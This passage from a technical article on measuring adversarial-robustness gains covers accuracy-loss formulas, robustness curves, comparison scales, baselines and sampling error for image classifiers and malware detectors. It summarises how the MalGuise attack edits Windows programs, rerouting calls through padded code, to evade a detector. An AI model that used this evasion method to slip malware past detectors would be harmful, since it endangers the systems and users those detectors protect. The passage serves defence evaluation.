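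A mostly ignores this cost in the tests with queries. Feature Distillation labels only 71.3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, yet it scores 96.6% under the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack. An attack would hardly correct a quarter of the pictures, so the 96.6% must refer to pictures that the defence had right beforehand. (In the tests without queries it scores 67.5%, so those tests probably included all pictures.)

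The 2019 paper has a measure that includes the cost. Let p be the undefended network's clean accuracy, γ the drop in clean accuracy that the defence causes, and α the attack success rate among pictures that the defended model classifies correctly. The defended model gets a share p − γ of all pictures right before the attack and keeps a share 1 − α of those, so its accuracy under attack over all pictures is (p − γ)(1 − α). The total loss, compared with having no defence and no attacker, is

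δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α

A smaller δ is better. The first term is the accuracy lost to the defence itself, and the second is the accuracy still lost to the attack. An undefended network has γ = 0, so its δ is p times the attack success rate against it. Subtracting the defended network's δ from the undefended network's δ gives the gain in accuracy over all pictures.

Applying the formula to the later study's CIFAR-10 figures, for untargeted MIM with queries and all the training data, gives the last two columns here:

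| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on pictures it had right | A | Accuracy under attack, all pictures | Gain, all pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.8% | 25.9% | | 24.0% | |
| BUZz-8 | 75.7% | 92.6% | 66.7 | 70.1% | 46.0 |
| BUZz-2 | 85.1% | 75.2% | 49.3 | 64.0% | 39.9 |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% | 57.8% | 31.9 | 41.3% | 17.2 |
| Feature Distillation | 71.3% | 39.7% | 13.8 | 28.3% | 4.3 |

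BUZz-8 loses about 21 points of its gain, and The Odds are Odd loses nearly half of its gain. BUZz-2 was 17 points behind BUZz-8 on A, but is only 6 points behind when we also count the pictures each defence gets wrong without an attacker.

Very different defences can have nearly the same δ. In the 2019 paper, BUZz-8 had γ = 0.17 and α = 0.07, and a four-network version had γ = 0.12 and α = 0.14, so both had a δ of about 0.23. Mahmood and colleagues suggest choosing between such defences by whether γ or α matters more. A single network that returned the null label whenever its top probability was below 0.99 did as well, with γ = 0.14 and α = 0.11. Much of the benefit on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from rejecting low-confidence pictures, which takes no extra networks. But the threshold offered only limited security on Fashion-MNIST, and an attacker could try to evade it with pictures that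 the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

The same paper gives a δ for a form of adversarial training that uses pictures made against other networks. The trained network's clean accuracy was 86% and the best attack succeeded 55% of the time, so δ was 0.54. The later study's figures give a δ of 0.69 for the undefended network. If the two experiments are comparable, the gain is about 15 points over all pictures.

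### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay

A and δ both describe the case where an attacker alters every input. Most systems also handle ordinary inputs, and on those the defence only does harm. Whether the defence is worth having depends on q, the share of inputs that an attacker alters.

Take an invented classifier with a clean accuracy of p = 0.90, which an attack defeats 90% of the time. A defence lowers clean accuracy by γ = 0.17 and cuts the attack success rate to α = 0.10. Under attack, the undefended model gets 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 of the inputs right, and the defended one gets 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.657. On a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, their accuracies are:

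undefended: 0.90(1 − q) + 0.09q = 0.90 − 0.81q

defended: 0.73(1 − q) + 0.657q = 0.73 − 0.073q

The two are equal when 0.17 = 0.737q, so q is about 0.23. If attackers alter fewer than 23% of the inputs, the defence causes more errors than it prevents, despite a gain of nearly 57 points under attack. In general, if G is the gain over all inputs, the break-even share is

q = γ / (γ + G)

With the CIFAR-10 figures in the table above, the break-even share is 16% for BUZz-2, 27% for BUZz-8, 55% for The Odds are Odd and 83% for Feature Distillation. BUZz-8 overtakes BUZz-2 in overall accuracy only when attackers alter about 61% of the inputs. When they alter a third, BUZz-2 therefore has the higher overall accuracy, even though BUZz-8 has the larger gain on either measure.

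This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If an error on an attacked input does w times as much harm as an error on an ordinary input, the break-even share becomes γ / (γ + wG). In the invented case, with w = 10, it falls from 23% to about 3%. A null label on an ordinary picture may also do less harm than a wrong label, because someone can check the picture by hand, and this would further lower the break-even share for defences such as BUZz. The operators of a spam filter and a malware detector with the same p, γ and α could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about the same defence.

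## How the two definitions are related and how the scale changes the ranking

One graph shows both the ratio of perturbation sizes and the difference in accuracy. Its horizontal axis is the perturbation budget and its vertical axis is accuracy under attack. Each model's robustness curve starts at its clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting this curve in place of accuracy at a single budget.

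On a plot of accuracy against perturbation budget, the accuracy difference is the vertical gap between the defended and undefended models' curves at one budget. The ratio of mean perturbation sizes is the ratio of the areas under the two curves.

### Why the area equals the mean perturbation

Let dᵢ be the minimal perturbation for picture i, and set dᵢ = 0 if the model gets the picture wrong before any attack. The model still labels picture i correctly at budget ε exactly when dᵢ > ε. Over n pictures, its accuracy under attack is therefore

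A(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[dᵢ > ε]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Picture i adds 1/n to the height of the curve from budget 0 up to dᵢ, and nothing after that. This is a strip of area dᵢ/n, so adding up the strips gives

∫₀^∞ A(ε) dε = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

Suppose three pictures need perturbations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The curve has height 1 up to a budget of 0.1, height 2/3 up to 0.2 and height 1/3 up to 0.6. The area under the curve is 0.1 + 0.067 + 0.133 = 0.3, which is also the mean of the three perturbation sizes.

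Now let D(ε) and V(ε) be the accuracies of the defended and undefended models, and let μ be the undefended model's mean perturbation. The gain as a ratio is then

η = ∫ D(ε) dε / ∫ V(ε) dε = 1 + (1/μ) ∫ (D(ε) − V(ε)) dε

The ratio adds up the accuracy gain over all budgets and compares the total with the undefended model's mean perturbation. The ratio and the gain at any one budget can't be worked out from each other.

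The identity holds for means, whereas a ratio of medians compares the budgets at which the two curves fall to 50%. It also requires both means to include the pictures that the models misclassify before any attack, counted as zero. Rahmati and colleagues used only correctly classified pictures, so their curves start at 100%. Multiplying such a mean by clean accuracy gives the area over all pictures. If a defence has a ratio of 4 on correctly classified pictures but lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 72%, its ratio over all pictures is 4 × 72/90 = 3.2.

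The mean perturbation is an older measure than the curve. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined a classifier's robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label it gives a picture. This average differs slightly from the area under the curve, because a picture that the model already gets wrong adds nothing to the area but still has some distance to the nearest change of label.

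After running a minimal-perturbation attack, an evaluator can get the whole curve of accuracy against budget with almost no extra computation. Carlini and colleagues point out that the evaluator only has to sort the distances and count how many exceed each budget. They also advise extending the budget axis until accuracy reaches 0%. This is also necessary for measuring the full area under the curve, because a curve that stops early leaves out part of the largest distances.

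### When the curves cross

If one curve lies above another at every budget, the area and the vertical gap favour the same model. The two measures can disagree when the curves cross. For example, suppose an attacker needs a perturbation of size 1 to fool an undefended model on each picture. Defence A changes this to 0.5 for half the pictures and 4 for the other half, while defence B raises it to 1.5 for all of them.

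| | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean perturbation | 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy at budget 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy at budget 1.2 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy at budget 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A has the larger ratio, 2.25 against 1.5 for B. But A lowers the model's accuracy by 50 points at a budget of 0.8, and at 1.2 it raises accuracy by 50 points, compared with 100 for B. A's ratio also depends heavily on the pictures that are hardest to attack. If attacking them took a budget of 40 instead of 4, the ratio would rise to about 20, but the accuracies in the table would stay the same.

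One remedy is to compute the area only up to a maximum budget, as *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recommends. Every distance above the maximum then counts as equal to the maximum. With a maximum of 2, A's mean falls to 1.25 and B's stays at 1.5, so B now ranks higher. The evaluator still has to choose a budget, but the result changes less abruptly with that choice than accuracy at a single budget does.

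Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that such reversals can happen at any budgets. For any two sets of budgets that do not overlap, they construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier makes fewer errors at every budget in one set and the second makes fewer at every budget in the other.

They also found reversals in real networks. They took a small CIFAR-10 network with standard training and compared it with four versions trained for robustness. One used ordinary adversarial training, and one used a robust loss. The other two used maximum-margin regularization, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures, either with adversarial training or for two norms at once. Subtracting the standard network's accuracy under PGD from each version's gives these gains, in percentage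 points:

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard accuracy | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial training | Margin, two norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 40% | 22 | 17 | 18 | 6 |
| 4/255 | 1% | 31 | 42 | 36 | 25 |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Adversarial training has the largest gain at 1/255 and the smallest at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10. Every gain must also return to zero as the budget grows, because an attacker with a large enough budget defeats both models.

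A developer who knows the test budget can also train for it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves for margin regularization with adversarial training bend at about the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues think this could be a sign of overfitting, where training moves the boundary just past the test budget and little further. The gain would then look better at that budget than at slightly larger ones. They checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget.

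### Four scales for the same success rates

Two success rates can be compared in several ways, even at a fixed budget. In an invented example, a white-box attack succeeds on 98% of pictures without a defence and 50% with it, while a black-box attack succeeds on 20% without the defence and 4% with it. If the models labelled all the pictures correctly before the attacks, the defence raises accuracy from 2% to 50% under the white-box attack and from 80% to 96% under the black-box attack.

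| Scale | White-box calculation | White-box | Black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 98 − 50 | 48 points | 16 points |
| Relative reduction in attack success | 48 / 98 | 49% | 80% |
| Accuracy ratio | 50 / 2 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | (98/2) / (50/50) | 49 | 6 |

On three of the scales, the defence helps more against the white-box attacker. On relative reduction, it helps more against the black-box attacker.

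**The difference** is the number of successful attacks that the defence prevents per 100 attempts. It is the right scale for totals. If a system faces 100 white-box and 900 black-box attacks, the defence prevents 48 white-box and 144 black-box successes, even though the gain per attack is smaller for the black-box attacker. Its weakness is that the gain cannot exceed the attack's success rate without a defence, so even a perfect defence could gain only 20 points against this black-box attack.

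**The relative reduction** is the share of successful attacks that the defence eliminates, so a perfect defence scores 100% whatever the baseline. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the ratio of the undefended success rate to the defended one is also the factor by which the defence increases the average number of attempts an attacker needs. That average rises from about 1 to 2 for the white-box attacker and from 5 to 25 for the black-box attacker. But the relative reduction is undefined when attacks on the undefended model never succeed, and unreliable when they rarely do. A fall from one success in 1,000 attempts to none counts as a 100% reduction, and a rise from 1% to 5% counts as −400%.

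**The accuracy ratio** is the defended model's accuracy under attack divided by the undefended model's. White-box attacks often reduce the undefended model's accuracy to almost zero, which makes the ratio very large or undefined. In the results from Risse and colleagues, adversarial training at 4/255 raises accuracy from 1% to 32%, a ratio of 32. Since the 1% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to 64. At 8/255 the standard network's accuracy rounds to zero, so the ratio can't be calculated from the published figures. A high baseline keeps the ratio small. If the undefended model's accuracy is 80%, the ratio can't exceed 1.25.

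The odds ratio divides the attacker's successes per failure without the defence by the same figure with it. It has no upper limit, and it gives the same factor whether you count the attacker's successes or the model's. The relative reduction and the accuracy ratio lack this symmetry, so they can disagree about the same attacks. But the odds ratio is undefined if the attacker always succeeds without the defence or never succeeds with it, and it is unstable close to those values. With 1,000 pictures, a 98% success rate leaves 20 correct answers. If there had been 15 or 25, the white-box odds ratio would have been 66 or 39 instead of 49. An odds ratio of 49 can also be misread as an almost complete defence, although half the white-box attacks still succeed.

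When several defences share one baseline and face the same attack, all four scales rank them in the same order, because each scale rises with the defended model's accuracy. The order can change only when the baselines differ, as they do between access levels. If a paper reports both success rates, readers can calculate whichever scale they need.

Changing the scale does not make two rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such faulty comparisons are common in AI red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

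### Distance from the best defence in a pool

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues compare a defence with the best results from a pool of defences, rather than with the undefended model. The pool has 20 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. For each network, they attacked 1,000 pictures in each of four norms: ℓ₂, ℓ∞, ℓ₀ (the number of values changed) and ℓ₁ (the sum of the absolute changes).

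They run several minimal-perturbation attacks on each picture and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds, d(x; f) for picture x and network f. The network's curve is the share of pictures for which this distance exceeds the budget:

ρ(ε; f) = (1/n) Σ 1[d(x; f) > ε]

They then build a "defence frontier" by taking, for each picture, the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves:

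d*(x) = max over f of d(x; f)

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a network's curve by the area under the frontier's curve. Both areas run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, so by the identity above

DOI(f) = mean of d(x; f) / mean of d*(x)

DOI is a ratio of perturbation sizes, like the gain used by Rahmati and colleagues, but its denominator comes from an imaginary best defence, called the frontier. Suppose fooling one network takes perturbations of 1 and 4 on two pictures, and fooling another takes 3 and 2. The frontier takes the larger value for each picture, 3 and 4, which gives a mean of 3.5. Both networks have a mean of 2.5, so each has a DOI of 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. A network reaches 1 only if it is best or tied for best on every picture. The highest ℓ∞ scores in the study are 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.9% on ImageNet.

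Scionis and colleagues wanted a ranking that does not depend on one budget. When they ranked the networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ₂. On ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. The accuracy differences behind these moves may be small, because a network can change places over a fraction of a point. Under ℓ∞, the researchers found only one pair of networks whose curves cross beyond the standard budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes presumably occur at smaller budgets.

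One ℓ₂ pair shows a large disagreement between accuracy and area. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, network C19 keeps 70.3% accuracy and network C9 keeps 58.9%, but their DOIs are 59.5% and 60.4%. If both had the same undefended baseline, C19's gain would be 11 points larger as an accuracy difference, while C9's would be about 1.5% larger as a ratio of DOIs. With 1,000 pictures, a 1.5% lead means little, but the ratio no longer shows C19's clear advantage.

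The DOI doesn't require choosing a budget, but it still requires choosing a norm, and the ranking depends on that choice. C6, trained against ℓ∞ changes, ranks first among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ and 16th under ℓ₂. C8, trained against ℓ₁ changes, ranks first under ℓ₁ and 16th under ℓ∞.

A DOI also doesn't show how much a defence has added. A score of 80% would be 40 times the undefended score if the same network scored 2% without its defence, but only a third higher if it scored 60%. The pool contains only robust networks, so this gain can't be calculated from the published scores. These scores also depend on each network's architecture and training data, not just its defence.

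The missing gain is easy to recover if someone attacks the undefended network in the same way. Dividing the defended network's DOI by the undefended network's cancels the frontier and leaves the ratio of mean perturbations. Because all the networks share the same frontier, adding a stronger defence to the pool can lower the existing networks' scores without changing their order.

The scores also depend on the attacks. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based white-box attacks, and they warn that such attacks do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain parts without usable gradients. More queries can only lower a network's measured curve, but they can raise or lower the measured gain. A weak attack on the defended network makes the gain too large, and a weak attack on the undefended one makes it too small.

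### Half-distortion

An earlier benchmark, *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021), also avoids a fixed budget. It measures the half-distortion, which is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to half of clean accuracy. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per value on the 0–255 scale, so moving every value by 1 is a distortion of 1.

They found that accuracy falls almost exponentially as the distortion s increases:

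A(s) = A(0) e^(−λs), with half-distortion s½ = ln 2 / λ

The exponential explained 99% of the variation on average. For each of 16 networks, they measured the half-distortion on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with one white-box attack and one decision-based attack, SurFree, which had 5,000 queries. The networks include three versions of ResNet-50, two of them with regular training from the software libraries torchvision and timm:

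| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular, torchvision | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| Regular, timm | 80.5% | 0.15 | 4.35 |
| Adversarially trained | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 |

Adversarial training has a white-box gain of about 26 and a black-box gain of 3.6 compared with the torchvision version, and gains of about 17 and 2.3 compared with the timm version. The black-box gain is much smaller in both cases, which agrees with what Rahmati and colleagues found using other decision-based attacks.

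The half-distortion leaves out clean accuracy. The area under an exponential curve is A(0) · s½ / ln 2, so the ratio of half-distortions equals the ratio of areas only if the two clean accuracies are equal. Including the clean accuracies of 77.9% and 60.8% lowers the white-box gain from 26 to 20.

These two curves also show how many accuracy differences can correspond to a single ratio. The exponential formula gives the following white-box accuracies for the torchvision and adversarially trained versions:

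| Distortion | Regular | Adversarially trained | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.9% | 60.8% | −17.1 points |
| 0.1 | 39.0% | 59.2% | 20.2 points |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 53.1% | 50.7 points |
| 2.56 | 0.0% | 30.4% | 30.4 points |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 4.1 points |

The accuracy curves cross at a distortion of about 0.04. The undefended network is more accurate below that point and the defended network above it, with the largest difference at a distortion of about 0.5. At a distortion of 10, the measured gain would be only 4 points, even though the defence makes the attacker's changes 26 times as large.

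### Other areas and baselines

*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also removes the effect of clean accuracy, by dividing the whole accuracy curve by its starting value before taking the area under it. Without this step, a model can appear more robust just because its clean accuracy is higher. The division makes sense for studying how quickly accuracy falls, but it hides any loss of clean accuracy caused by a defence.

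A measure called ARA includes only the area under the curve that lies above the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. Without this restriction, a useless classifier that answers "cat" for every picture would have an infinite area, because it gets a tenth of the pictures right at any budget. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) objects that ARA still counts the whole curve regardless of how anyone plans to use the model. It proposes setting a minimum acceptable performance and measuring how much of the plausible range of perturbations the model can withstand before falling below it.

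Changing what the curve measures can reverse the sign of a gain. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) replace accuracy with the model's confidence margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong one, and count it as zero once the model errs. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression of the inputs raised accuracy under an ℓ₂ attack from 0.35% to 7.61% but lowered the area under the confidence curve from 0.169 to 0.052. This conflict is visible only because Guo and colleagues also reported results for the undefended network.

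*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses a fixed model as the reference. It tests classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, none of them chosen by an attacker. For each kind, it adds up a network's error rates at five levels of severity and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet, an older classifier. The average of these 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

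ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures. But it also makes fewer errors on clean ones, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error first, ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, so corruption degrades it slightly more than AlexNet. Neither figure measures the gain from a defence, because the two networks have different architectures. The paper also compares ResNet-50 with and without a defence. Adjusting the contrast of the pictures before classification lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 74.5%.

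The choice of baseline can change how networks rank when their scaled error rates are averaged over several kinds of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" as the divisor, but this is true only for a single kind of corruption. Suppose network X has error rates of 30% and 60% on two kinds of corruption, and network Y has 45% and 50%. Dividing by a baseline with error rates of 50% and 100% gives averages of 0.60 for X and 0.70 for Y, so X is better. If the baseline's error rates are 100% and 50%, the averages are 0.75 for X and 0.725 for Y, so Y is better.

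Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, divide by the accuracy of adversarially trained networks instead. Their score for an attack adds up a model's accuracy at six perturbation sizes and compares this with the best that adversarial training against the same attack achieves:

UAR = 100 × Σ accuracy of the model / Σ best accuracy from adversarial training

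A score of 100 means the model resists the attack as well as models trained specifically against it. To test defences on attacks their designers had not prepared for, Kang and colleagues average this score over six unusual attacks, including artificial fog and snow optimized to cause errors.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network with no defence has an average score of 14.0 over six attacks. Training against ℓ∞ changes of size 4 raises the average to 42.3, a gain of 28.3 points, and training against changes of size 16 raises it to 37.5, a gain of 23.5 points. Against the ℓ∞ attack alone, training at size 16 gives the larger gain, 81.8 points compared with 64.8 at size 4. Dividing two models' scores cancels the adversarially trained reference for a single attack, as with the DOI, but not for the average over six attacks, because each attack has a different divisor.

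*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines two measures of robustness to natural changes in test data. Relative robustness is accuracy on the changed data with an intervention minus accuracy without it, the same subtraction that Mahmood and colleagues make for attacks. Effective robustness is accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy expected of a standard model that does equally well on the original data.

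The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose a standard model gets 80% on the original data and 60% on the changed data. An intervention lowers these to 70% and 58%, but standard models with 70% on the original data usually get only 50% on the changed data. Effective robustness is then +8 points, although the intervention lowered accuracy on both sets. The study's criterion is therefore that both measures be positive, and few of the models tested met it.

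## Choosing the undefended baseline and the test inputs

A robustness gain is the difference in robustness between a defended model and an undefended one. It measures the effect of the defence only if the models differ in no other way, so they should have the same architecture, training data, length of training and software. The evaluator should also attack both on inputs that favour neither.

### Matching the baseline

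Mahmood and colleagues did not match the baseline to the k-WTA defence, because they built the undefended ResNet-56 in Keras and the k-WTA version in PyTorch. They attribute the k-WTA version's five-point deficit in clean accuracy to this difference in software, but they didn't test an undefended ResNet-56 in PyTorch, so we can't tell whether they are right. If that network also scored five points lower, it would be the right baseline for k-WTA, but if it scored as well as the Keras one, the deficit would be due to the defence.

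ECOC was also only loosely matched to its baseline. It used its designers' own small networks, trained for 400 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the baseline. Training can affect accuracy a great deal. When Mahmood and colleagues took a finished ResNet-56 and trained it for another 50 passes on BaRT's transformed pictures, it reached 62.7% clean accuracy. Training from scratch for 200 passes gave 70.5%, so they used that version. Unequal tuning can also bias a comparison. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), recommends tuning every defence by the same amount.

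Clean accuracy needs different treatment, because a defence often changes it. Once everything else matches, any difference in clean accuracy is an effect of the defence, and the evaluator should report it rather than remove it. Under a weak attack, this difference can make up nearly the whole gain. In the tests without queries, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack left the undefended network at 92.3%, half a point below its clean accuracy. BaRT's gain under that attack was −7.0 points with one transformation and −45.7 with ten. Its clean accuracy fell by 7.1 and 44.1 points, so these gains mostly reflect lost clean accuracy and are almost no evidence about resistance to attack.

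Combining defences also makes it hard to tell which one produced a gain, which is why Mahmood and colleagues left adversarial training out. Suppose a developer adds adversarial training and an image transformation together, and accuracy under attack rises from 5% to 50%. If adversarial training alone would have reached 46%, the transformation added only 4 points. An evaluator who wants to keep adversarial training can test all four combinations (neither, each alone and both), which also shows whether the transformation still helps a network that is already robust. Evaluators of language models likewise have to decide whether a model that has had safety training counts as undefended.

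A defence can even change the task. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors. The baseline models chose between two labels, "normal" and "attack", while the adversarially trained ones had a third, "adversarial". The average attack success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra label. Testing an adversarially trained model with two labels would have helped separate them. The study reports a reduction of 44.46%, but the two rates give a reduction of 55%. The reported figure may come from the share of successes that remains, which is about 45%.

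Readers who want to add a missing baseline to published results will often find only an undefended model with a similar architecture, not the same one. *VanillaBench* compared the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks with that of undefended ones. At the 8/255 budget, the robust networks were on average 12.0 points behind the best undefended model, but only 7.6 behind one with a matching architecture. Across its four leaderboards, it found an undefended model with exactly the same architecture for just 90 of 186 robust models, and used a related architecture for 94 others. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares quick forms of adversarial training, avoids the problem by running every method on the same architecture.

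An imperfect baseline distorts an accuracy difference least under a strong white-box attack, because almost any undefended network then scores close to zero. It matters more for ratios and for black-box attacks. In the ROBIC benchmark, for example, the same adversarially trained network has a white-box gain of 26 when measured against one regular ResNet-50 and 17 against another.

### Which inputs to count

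Evaluators can score each model on all the inputs, only those it classifies correctly before the attack, or only those that every model classifies correctly before the attack. In a hypothetical test with 100 inputs, the undefended model gets 90 right before the attack and 27 after it, while the defended model gets 70 right before and 50 after. Both models get the same 60 inputs right before the attack. Of those 60, the undefended model still gets 27 right after the attack and the defended model 48.

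| Inputs counted | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| Those each model had right | 27/90 = 30% | 50/70 = 71% | 41 points |
| The 60 that both had right | 27/60 = 45% | 48/60 = 80% | 35 points |

Only the first count includes the 20 points of clean accuracy that the model loses when the defence is added. Counting only the inputs each model got right before the attack also means the two models are tested on different inputs. The undefended model is tested on 30 inputs that the defended model had already got wrong, and these are probably harder than average. Using only the inputs both models got right removes this advantage for the defended model, but it covers only 60 of the 100 inputs.

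### A common set of malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) uses a common set to compare nine versions of AdvDA, a detector that turns a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. Because malware changes quickly, the detector retrains each month on old labelled programs from March to May 2024 plus 500 newer ones, and learns internal features that look alike for old and new. The researchers tested it on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024. They set the detection threshold so that about 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless programs would raise a false alarm.

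The white-box attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 2/255 or 8/255. It changes the image rather than the program, so the resulting image may not correspond to a program that runs. MalGuise, the score-based black-box attack, edits the program itself. It reroutes a subroutine call through new code at the end of the file. The new code contains the original call and some instructions that do nothing, so the program works as before but its image changes. MalGuise uses the detector's malware score to search for the best calls to reroute, in up to six rounds of 40 tries, and may enlarge the file by at most 5%.

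Eight of the nine versions had a defence. Six used DART, a form of adversarial training with PGD. Li and colleagues trained three kinds of DART model, each at both PGD budgets. All three kinds trained on attacked versions of the new programs but treated the old ones differently. "Clean" left them unaltered, "adv" attacked them to cause wrong labels, and "kl" attacked them to shift the predicted probabilities as far as possible. The other two defended versions trained on programs that MalGuise had altered, either the new ones only ("clean") or the old ones as well ("adv").

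The table gives attack success rates on the common set, averaged over the five months and three thresholds, and the share of all unaltered malware that each version detects:

| Detector | PGD at 8/255 | MalGuise | Malware detected, no attack | Training hours per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| DART clean, 2/255 | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
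| DART adv, 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| DART kl, 2/255 | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| DART clean, 8/255 | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| DART adv, 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| DART kl, 8/255 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise clean | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise adv | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each family of defences helped mainly against the attack it was trained on. DART adv at 8/255 gained 87.9 points against PGD and 2.7 against MalGuise, and some other DART versions did slightly worse against MalGuise than no defence did. The two MalGuise-trained versions gained 7.8 and 9.7 points against MalGuise and nothing against PGD.

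The DART gains also depended on the training budget. Against PGD at 2/255, the undefended detector failed every time, while the versions trained at that budget cut the attack's success rate to 28.6% (clean), 3.2% (adv) and 3.7% (kl). Against PGD at 8/255, the same three versions failed at least three quarters of the time. Attacking the old programs in training was therefore essential for DART. For MalGuise it added only 1.9 points and more than halved the detection of ordinary malware. Li and colleagues suggest that PGD's changes follow patterns that carry over from old malware to new, whereas MalGuise's depend on the individual program.

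The baseline is a close match because all nine versions share an architecture and training settings, but the defended versions start from the finished AdvDA weights and train further. A better baseline would train AdvDA further on unaltered programs. Extra training is unlikely to explain a gain of 88 points against PGD, but it could explain part of an 8-point gain against MalGuise.

### Fair but unrepresentative

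Because each version has its own threshold and so detects different malware, Li and colleagues attacked only the malware that all nine versions detected at a given false-alarm rate. This common set made the test the same for every version, but it was small. At the strictest threshold, it included 54 of the 1,337 malware samples collected in September. The largest set, for November at the loosest threshold, included 541 of 1,210.

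The common set can't be larger than the number of programs that the weakest version detects. MalGuise adv misses more than two thirds of ordinary malware, so a version that few people would deploy largely determined which malware the other eight were tested on. The remaining programs are the ones all the versions detect most confidently. The common set leaves out many programs just above the detection threshold, which are easier to push below it, so the success rates are probably lower than they would be on all detected malware. Since the MalGuise gain can't exceed the undefended rate of 12.9%, the common set may also have reduced that gain.

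Li and colleagues attribute the 12.9% mainly to the ResNet-18, which they think is insensitive to small local changes in the image. As a check, they ran MalGuise on the same malware against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. This shows that their copy of the attack works, but it doesn't rule out a selection effect, because they hadn't chosen the malware based on how confidently MalConv classified it.

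Results on a common set also don't show how much malware each detector misses before any attack. The MalGuise attack has its lowest success rate in the table against MalGuise adv, but if the common-set rates held for all detected malware, MalGuise adv would catch only about 30% of attacked malware (31.3% × 0.968). On the same assumption, the undefended detector would catch about 61% and MalGuise clean about 66%.

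Measuring a gain only requires testing the undefended model and one defended model on the same inputs. A separate common set for each pair would be larger than one shared by all the models, and adding a ninth detector would not change the results for the other eight. A set shared by all the models is needed only to rank the defences against each other. Results on all inputs are also worth reporting, whichever set is used.

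### Sampling error and pairing

Suppose an evaluator attacks 300 inputs on each model, and each model still classifies about half of them correctly. The standard error of each accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 points. If the two samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.9²), or 4.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so a measured gain of 7 points could easily be due to chance. In the malware study, if the samples are treated as separate, a fall from 13% to 5% would have a margin of about 11 points on the smallest common set and 3 points on the largest.

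Using the same inputs for both models can narrow the margin. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing language models, and the calculation is the same here. Let b be the number of inputs that only the defended model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the undefended model gets right. Inputs on which the models agree cancel out, so the gain is d = (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

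√( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )

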